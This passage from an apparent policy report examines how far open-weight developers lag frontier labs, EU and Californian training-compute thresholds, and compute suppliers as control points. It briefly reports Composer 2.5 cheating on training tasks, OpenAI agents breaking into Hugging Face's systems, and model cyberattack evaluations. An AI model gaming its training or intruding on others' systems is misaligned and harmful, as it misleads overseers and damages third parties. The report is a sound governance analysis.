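The same reasoning gives a formula for the lag. Effective compute means training compute adjusted for better methods. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and that the follower uses equally good methods but always has 1/k as much compute. The follower is then where the leader was when its effective compute was k times smaller, so

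**lag in years = ln k ÷ ln G**

For G, this report uses Gundlach and colleagues' historical figures, in which the compute used for the largest models grew fivefold each year. The next table multiplies that growth by each rate of efficiency improvement. Its middle columns work backwards from a measured lag to the compute advantage that would explain it.

| Efficiency gain per year | G | k implied by a 4-month lag | k implied by an 8-month lag | Lag if k = 10 | Lag if k = 100 |
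|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 6 times | 30 | 3.1 | 9.7 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 16 times | 80 | 4.3 | 19 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 60 times | 300 | 6.7 | 45 | 5 months | 10 months |

If open-weight models are only four months behind, their developers should have between about a seventh and two-fifths of the leaders' compute. They appear to have much less. Anthropic outspends MiniMax and Z.ai tenfold, and the estimate for GPT-5 is eleven times the one for Kimi K2.5.

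Tests that overstate followers' performance could explain the whole discrepancy. With a lag of eight months and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the formula gives a k of almost exactly ten. The match is partly luck because the inputs are so uncertain, but it means an eight-month lag needs no special explanation.

Distillation could explain much of it too. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way. For comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to other models. Epoch thinks distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation makes the followers three times as efficient, k falls from 10 to 3.3, and with G at 30 the lag falls from eight months to just over four.

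An outside firm's k may be high mainly because the firm built on someone else's model. The thirty-person company would do only 6% of the computation behind its version of Kimi K2.5. If we counted only that 6%, the company's k would be about 17 times as high as the model's.

Public scores may also err in the opposite direction and understate the lag, because leading labs don't always release their best models and the tests can't measure unreleased ones. The implied compute advantage may therefore be larger than the scores suggest.

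### Why a large advantage might stop mattering

Gundlach and colleagues argue that a growing lead in compute eventually buys very little. They start from a standard relationship between compute and a model's loss:

**loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × compute^(−0.155)**

More compute cannot reduce the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by 30%, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

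They then compare a leader with a developer who spends $1,000 on each model. Both start with the same compute and benefit equally from cheaper chips and better methods, but the leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. The values in the table follow from their formula and growth rates.

| Years after the start | Leader's advantage in compute | Gap in loss | Small developer's lag |
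|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | about 340,000 times | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

The gap in loss between the leader's model and a small developer's peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's compute advantage keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small developers' models will approach the best ones. But in the same calculation the small developer falls further behind in time, and after ten years its model is as good as the leader's was almost five years earlier. Whether that counts as catching up depends on how much those five years of progress matter.

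A small difference in loss can matter a lot in long tasks. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 90%, they look similar on single questions. But on a task that requires getting all 20 steps right, the stronger model succeeds 36% of the time and the weaker one 12%. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps.

Their data support the argument more strongly for using models than for training them. They compared the best models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens with the best models at any price, and found that the gap on a knowledge test had closed quickly. They had no good data on training compute, so they used parameter counts as a stand-in. By that measure the gap looked constant or growing, though they call the result inconclusive.

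They also acknowledge that the formula describes models that learn from a fixed body of human text. With reinforcement learning and synthetic data, models can learn things that the text doesn't contain, and nobody knows whether the same diminishing returns apply. This is a serious limitation because developers now put much of their compute into these methods.

### What could keep the leaders ahead

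Epoch AI argues that a lab with a tenth of the compute probably can't keep up through better methods alone. Leading labs can run more experiments, and some inventions, such as the Transformer architecture that nearly all language models use, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Even if a follower could copy a new method on the day of its release, it might need three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. Smaller labs have more reason to try risky ideas that save compute, but leading labs can copy those too, especially when the smaller labs publish them.

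Running models also takes compute, both to serve customers and to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing 3–4-fold a year while demand grows about 10-fold, though it cautions that the two are hard to compare. A shortage would probably hurt firms without long contracts most. But Gundlach and colleagues argue that extra compute for running models largely substitutes for training compute, so it should show the same diminishing returns.

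Leading labs also have data that no one else can download. The WeirdML team speculates that the labs' many business customers give them more varied data and more feedback from real use, which would make outside firms lag further behind on real tasks than on any benchmark. An outside firm with a large product, such as Cursor, can collect the same kind of data in its own field.

AI may also speed up the leading labs' own research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. This suggests faster programming, but better code doesn't automatically produce better models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in November 2026. Its estimate is subjective,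 and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it could help other developers, according to Globaia. Outside firms can't copy methods that the labs keep secret.

A lag measured in months can hide how much the leaders' advantage in effective compute has grown. Suppose AI research tools raise the leaders' growth in effective compute from 30-fold to 45-fold a year, while the followers' stays at 30-fold. A tenfold advantage would become a 34-fold advantage after three years, but the lag would grow only from eight months to eleven, because the leaders would be making more progress each month.

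Outside firms' measured lag behind the leading labs has stayed within about a year since early 2025, even though the leading labs' budgets have grown. But outside firms have relied on open publication and on access to the leading labs' models during that time, and the leading labs could restrict both.

### What spreads first

Followers catch up fastest on tasks with short, checkable answers. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, scored 83.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, it scored 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1 and 25% for random guessing. The small model apparently learned the procedures for solving mathematics problems but lacked R1's scientific knowledge.

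Outside firms also catch up quickly in everyday coding. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see) as soon as it came out on 16 July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. For an outside firm that wants to build a coding product, the leading labs' advantage may therefore be smaller than any general index suggests.

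Kimi K3 was much weaker than the leading American models at attacking software. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most severe kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved this for about half of the flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

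The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. Public versions of the American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a developer that trained a model on their answers would get plenty of ordinary code but few working exploits. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the difficulty of long tasks may also contribute to the gap.

### Why a fixed level of danger matters

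Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs a model good enough to get past that hospital's defences, not the best model available. Once anyone can download such a model, the leading labs' better models help the hospital only if it can use them for defence.

Kimi K3 lags behind the leading models in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, but was still able to complete one. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading models, and completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, though one success in ten attempts is thin evidence for that rate. The simulated network has no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems.

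These attempts can be cheap. AISI estimates that one full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of around $1,000 each, which many criminals could afford.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026 it recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would reach that level between August and November. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its earlier measurements whether this would happen. Once an open-weight model is released, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

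Pilz, Heim and Brown find it somewhat reassuring that the developers with the most compute usually discover a dangerous ability first, because those developers and governments can then study it and build defences before others have it. This only works if the leading labs look for such abilities and share what they find in time.

Open-weight models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a system which stops one attack can help prevent millions more. In the same article, Papadatos called this overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their methods in a week. A hospital that takes a year to replace an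 old system would not finish within even the longest of the measured lags.

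## Training-compute thresholds and the models that fall below them

Defenders can use the months before a dangerous ability spreads only if they know the ability exists. Lawmakers in the EU and several American states want early notice of the most capable models, and they use training compute to decide which developers must give it. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and California's is 10²⁶. Of the outside firms whose training compute can be estimated, all except Cursor fall below both thresholds.

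### Why laws use training compute

Ideally, the strictest rules would apply to the most dangerous models. But Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then someone may have stolen or misused it.

A developer can work out a model's training compute before the main run, because it has to choose the model's size, collect the training text and reserve chips by then. EU law relies on this and requires developers to estimate the total before the main run and to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

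A compute threshold also exempts small developers. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 6.9 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI's chips, nearly seven times the size of the largest British compute awards. A company that can pay for that much compute can probably pay for safety tests and lawyers too. Belfield expected such rules to concern only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He said this depends on compute continuing to drive progress, and that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case.

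Enforcement is harder because regulators mostly have to trust the developer's own figure, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. The EU also allows a 30% margin of error, so a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold.

### The thresholds in European and American law

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines set the lower threshold at 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, images or video. Above it, a developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The hypothetical thirty-person company's planned run of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP would exceed this threshold.

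The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any serious risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties apply to open-source models too.

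The developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to provide the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that amendments in July postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the duties for general-purpose models in force.

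California's SB 53 combines a compute test with a revenue test. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains one must publish a short report when they release it, including information such as the model's intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

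A developer with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

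New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, using the same compute and revenue thresholds. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 also combines a compute test with a revenue test.

### Which runs cross the lines

The next table compares rough training-compute estimates for individual runs with the European and Californian thresholds. The last column gives the main reason the result of each comparison could change.

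| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line, 10²⁵ | California's line, 10²⁶ | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen Sovereign, Cosine's own training | up to 7.2 × 10²³ | below | below | The starting model, which Cosine hasn't named |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | below | below | Synthetic data, though probably not by enough |
| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | below | below | Post-training that used three times as much as the main run |
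| All of Isambard-AI for 30 days | 2.8–5.6 × 10²⁴ | below | below | A run of 54 days or more at 40% utilisation |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | below | below | Another 50% of compute |
| Composer 2 | 2.4–3.0 × 10²⁵ | above | below | What Cursor means by "compute" |
| Composer 2.5 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | above | below | What Cursor means by "compute" |
| Grok 4.5 | perhaps 4 × 10²⁶ | above | above | Whether Cursor's claim of ten times the compute held |

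For most of these runs, the margin is wide enough to survive a different way of counting. The European rule counts private synthetic data, for instance, but even if DatologyAI's 2,048 H100s had run at full speed for a whole month, they would have added only

2,048 × 10¹⁵ × (2.59 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

for a total of about 6.6 × 10²⁴. Apertus is closer to the line. A developer that pre-trained a similar model and then put half as much compute again into reinforcement learning would cross it.

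The estimates for the Composer models are less certain. If Cursor's percentages refer to chip time, and its chips ran less efficiently than Moonshot's, the total falls to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Composer 2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2.5. Both would still be above the European threshold, but Composer 2 could fall below it if a few more assumptions were wrong.

The counting rule matters most for distillation. Under the European guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate private training answers but not the compute used to train the model that wrote them. Suppose a teacher model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, generating its answers took 10²³, and training a student on them took 10²⁴. The developer counts only 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the student, although some of the student's ability comes from a model that took about ninety times as much compute to train. A firm can therefore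 use distillation to get closer to the frontier while staying well below the threshold.

Firms that use public computing time are unlikely to cross the EU's training-compute threshold by accident. Even a team using all of Isambard-AI would need almost two months at good efficiency to reach it. Cursor, which did cross it, had tens of thousands of GPUs.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

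Under the European guidelines, a firm that customises an open-weight model counts as the provider of the modified model only if it changes the model significantly. This is because few small firms could afford to use such a model if they had to document and test it as its original developer did. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A firm below that threshold has no duties as a model provider, while a firm above it must document its own changes and new training data but doesn't have to repeat the original developer's paperwork.

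Composer 2's base model, Kimi K2.5, took about 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit is 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's own training took an estimated 1.8 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at least nine times the limit, which would make Cursor the provider.

That conclusion is fairly robust. Even on the lower reading of Cursor's figures, its training took about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the limit. For an ordinary model, the one-third test may also exclude much of the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning, because the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. If Cursor trained on a tenth of what its model generated, about a quarter of the operations would count. Cursor would fall just short of a third only if the lower figure were correct and this exclusion applied in full.

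Composer 2 would also be classified as posing systemic risk if Kimi K2.5 already was. By the estimate above, Kimi K2.5 falls below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though the compute Moonshot used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which it hasn't published, could narrow the gap. But the guidelines also say that a model's total should include the compute used to train any parameters it started from. Composer 2's total is then the 2.4 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP shown in the table, which is above the threshold, so Cursor would have to notify the Commission. Cursor could then argue that a model specialised in coding isn't among the most advanced general-purpose models.

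When the Commission drafted the guidelines in 2025, its AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to make a downstream firm responsible for a systemic-risk model, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The final version says that few modifications may meet the one-third test. Less than a year later, Cursor was using several times as much compute to modify a model as the original developer had used to train it.

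A relative limit produces some odd results for smaller firms. If Cosine started Lumen Sovereign from a model that took as much compute as Kimi K2, the limit would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, and Cosine's budget of at most 7.2 × 10²³ would fall below it. The same training on a model half that size would exceed the limit. Cosine could therefore avoid duties in the EU by choosing a larger base, even though it plans to change the model's size and structure. (The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant.)

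The rule is much stricter when a firm can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute. The limit is then a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The thirty-person company could put 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP into Kimi K2.5 without becoming a provider, because Moonshot has published its token counts. If Moonshot had kept them secret and the company had no other way to estimate the total, the same work would use about eleven times the limit.

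California adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. By that count, Composer 2 used at most 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. Cursor's revenue of about $2 billion a year was well above the $500 million line, but that line applies only to developers that have trained a frontier model.

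The law is less clear about a small firm that slightly modifies an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The modified model seems to qualify as a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which could exclude compute used in someone else's training run. None of the large open-weight models discussed above raises this problem yet, but one may soon.

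### How a fixed threshold ages

Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The table applies that rate to a result that first required 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column converts the compute into time on Isambard-AI's chips at 40% utilisation.

| Years later | Compute needed (FLOP) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.9 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 million |
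| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 190,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 32,000 |

After two years, a start-up could match the old result with a fifth of the largest British award. After three, the training compute needed would fall below even the EU's 10²³ threshold. The rate varies by ability, and the slower published estimates would roughly double these times, but the compute needed would still fall.

A faster example is Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 within six months. Kimi K2.5 is probably below the European compute threshold, while GPT-5 is well above it, with training compute that Epoch estimates at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-5 had an ability worth regulating, Kimi K2.5 may have had much the same ability without automatically triggering the strict duties.

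The definition of high-impact capabilities makes this harder to fix. It compares a model with the most advanced ones, and according to the Commission's guidelines, the standard will move as those improve. But the skill needed to break into a poorly protected hospital's network stays the same, so a model can be dangerous to that hospital and still be too far behind the most advanced models to meet the definition.

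California's SB 53 states that legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and could then require more legislation.

The European threshold also covers more and more models, because training runs keep using more compute. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. The threshold was meant for a few exceptional models, but it could soon apply to many ordinary ones while missing models trained with less compute whose abilities were exceptional two years earlier.

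A fixed threshold is still good at catching the first developer to reach a new level of general ability. That developer trains its model before anyone has found a method that needs less compute, and it usually has more compute than its rivals. If a new ability first appears in a model that took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, that model is far above the European threshold. At Epoch's rate, anyone who repeats the result within about a year also has to exceed the threshold. Regulators would at least learn about the ability before most firms outside the leading labs could reproduce it.

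A training-compute threshold only works if it is low enough. Epoch estimates that GPT-5's training compute fell below California's frontier-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although GPT-5 was one of the best models in the world when it came out. The estimate could be too low, but it suggests that the threshold can miss even a leading lab's flagship.

Specialised models are another exception. The start-up EvolutionaryScale used only about 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, partly because of the unusual kind of data it handles. A firm can be the first to develop a model with a dangerous ability in biology while using far less compute than the largest training runs.

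### Lowering or raising the line

To keep covering a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the AI Act came into force in August 2024, the threshold would have had to fall to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP by August 2026. It would then cover Trinity Large, Marin, Apertus, TildeOpen and the thirty-person company's planned model. Most of these are well behind the frontier. Their developers would have to pay for security and risk assessments, and the Commission would have many more reports to read.

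Others want to raise the threshold instead. An outside study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), which the European Commission's research service published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes reviewing the threshold regularly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the study also recommends raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP. That would keep the rules focused on the largest developers, but both Composer models would then fall below the threshold, as would GPT-5 if Epoch's estimate is right.

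The disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. A single threshold can't both identify the leading developers and catch every model above a fixed level of danger. The first purpose requires raising it as those developers' budgets grow, and the second requires lowering it as training a model that dangerous takes less compute.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the Act gives experts no formula for choosing the new number. Frequent changes would make planning harder for a developer whose project takes six to nine months. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it hadn't committed to an update.

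California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both considerations favour keeping some kind of compute test. The legislature would still have to enact any changes.

### Testing abilities, company size and use

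Testing what a model can do would deal more directly with dangerous models trained with little compute. A regulator could set a fixed standard, such as completing a simulated attack on a company network, and apply it regardless of how much compute the developer used. But no one can test a model until the developer has trained it, and the developer may release its parameters before anyone does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that tests shouldn't be the main threshold because they can't cover every risk an advanced model might pose.

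Good tests need expert staff as well. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its new powers began. A team of that size might examine a few models closely, but it could hardly examine every open-weight release and its modified versions. The Commission had also given lower priority in 2026 to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. Clearer criteria would make it easier to designate a model below the compute threshold.

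A more practical system might use compute to decide which firms must notify the regulator and tests to decide which have heavier duties. A low compute threshold for notification would be a small burden on small firms if they only had to submit a short form and run a few standard tests. The threshold would still miss firms that hide their training or get their data by distilling another company's model.

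A company's size is easier to check than its model's ability. California's revenue test lets a start-up publish a simpler report than OpenAI has to, even if both train a frontier model. But revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A young company with billions from investors and few customers could train a very capable model and still have the lighter duties. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre have proposed counting a model's users instead, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. User counts are a better guide to harms that grow with a model's popularity, such as misleading millions of people, than to cyberattacks, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

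Some researchers want rules on running models as well as training them. A developer can often improve a model's results without more training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers once, but only 10²⁴ if it uses enough extra computation when it runs. A training threshold would miss the second model. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts to attack a simulated network, which suggests how repetition can make up for a weaker model.

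Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor or control running models and finds that some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but the ratings assume that a cooperative company is running the model. None of the methods holds up well against a state that runs the model itself, and further training can remove safeguards built into the model. Checking individual requests also intrudes far more on users' privacy than recording a few large training runs. Rules based on these methods would work best for commercial services and worst for someone running a downloaded model on their own machines.

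### Safety testing by firms below the lines

Firms below the thresholds can still test their models and publish the results, though California's law doesn't require them to.

Arcee promoted Trinity Large's scores on benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and work as an agent, none of which measures whether the model would help someone break into a network or make a weapon. Cursor was more open about one safety problem, Composer 2.5's cheating on training tasks. That disclosure is useful to other developers, but it doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker.

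Government institutes have done more revealing work on models from companies outside the leading labs. The American and British tests of Kimi K3, for instance, measured how often it could exploit real flaws in a browser. But these tests happen only if an institute chooses to examine a model, and it may never notice a specialist model from a small company.

Cosine's Lumen Sovereign would be a good candidate. Cosine wants it to help test computer security, and attackers can use the same skills, but the company's roadmap still had no test scores in late November.

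## Compute suppliers as a point of control

Most outside firms rent or borrow their chips, so the chips' owners decide whether a training run happens. Prime Intellect could have refused to serve Arcee, and the University of Bristol could refuse Cosine's jobs. Governments that want to oversee AI development could therefore work through suppliers, which are far fewer than developers. Prime Intellect alone has thousands of customers. Belfield counts only one to three companies worldwide at many steps in making AI chips, while each good that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

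Chip makers can also set terms for the companies that rent out their chips. Rental companies are chip makers' preferred buyers because they pool many customers' demand, according to Mondaq's *GPUaaS*, but they still depend on chip makers for supply. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that rental companies outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track the location of Nvidia's processors, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

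### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips they are renting and for how long, but it may not know the customer well. Cloud companies differ in what details they collect before opening an account, but they normally want an email address and a payment method, according to responses summarised in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. A customer that negotiates a contract for thousands of chips has to reveal more. But if the customer rents from a reseller, the owner of the hardware may never learn who the final customer is.

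A compute provider knows how many chips a customer leased and for how long, so it can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. For Arcee's Trinity Large, that maximum was 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the training run used only about a tenth of that. A provider that reported every lease large enough to cross the threshold would have reported Arcee unnecessarily.

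A compute provider can also underestimate the importance of a lease. If the thirty-person company trained Kimi K2.5 further, its provider would see only that extra training, not the much larger amount of computation Moonshot had already done.

A compute provider can't normally see what a customer is training a model for or what data it uses. Power use and network traffic may suggest that the customer is training a model rather than serving one, but they don't show whether the model is learning to process insurance claims or to attack networks. Customers would object to closer inspection, especially those that rent from a competitor, as Anthropic does from SpaceX. The provider also can't tell how capable the model will be, which even its developer doesn't know before testing it.

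Belfield describes a way to audit data centres without reading anyone's data. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. This could expose a large secret run, but the auditor would not know what the model could do.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Some respondents to an earlier consultation warned that skilled attackers would get around identity checks. Others said that a power to cut off foreign accounts would drive customers to providers in other countries. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC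 Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, is much milder. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, but wouldn't require them to, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The libertarian Cato Institute opposes broad identity checks in AI, though it accepts them in narrow cases such as early access to the most advanced systems. Its paper *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that regulators can't easily separate dangerous cyber work from routine cyber work, so companies may avoid the field and leave fewer people working on defence. It also points out that nobody has properly tested milder measures first, such as heavier penalties or better-funded enforcement.

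These objections are weaker for large clusters than for everyday use of AI. Few customers rent 2,048 linked chips, and those who do have already signed a contract with the provider. Recording their names doesn't require anyone to judge what they are working on, and it intrudes little on the privacy of ordinary users.

### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had once advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider doesn't send the customer any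 goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft of another rule, which would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Customer checks remained mainly as conditions in individual deals and licences, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains.

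An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 directly covers renting computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission before it starts such a service, and those already providing one have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content.

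The rule sets the limit in units of total processing performance (TPP), which combine a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × bits per number**

An H100 has a TPP of about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The rule's limit of 12 million therefore corresponds to about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would deliver

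750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in a year. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But a Chinese firm that had the whole amount to itself could repeat the pre-training of Kimi K2 in about four months. Repeating all the training behind Composer 2.5 would take over four years. The limit is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a company trying to reach the frontier than to one training an ordinary large model.

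The limit seems to apply to all of a data centre's restricted customers together, and it counts data centres that share workloads as one. Developers can spread training over smaller sites, which makes any such limit harder to enforce.

A rule described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) requires exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent.

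These checks depend on the customer's nationality, not on the model it plans to train. A British start-up could rent chips that a Chinese start-up could not, even if both planned to train the same model in the same data centre. Neither the November rule nor the 2024 proposal would have required Prime Intellect to report Arcee's training run, because Arcee is American.

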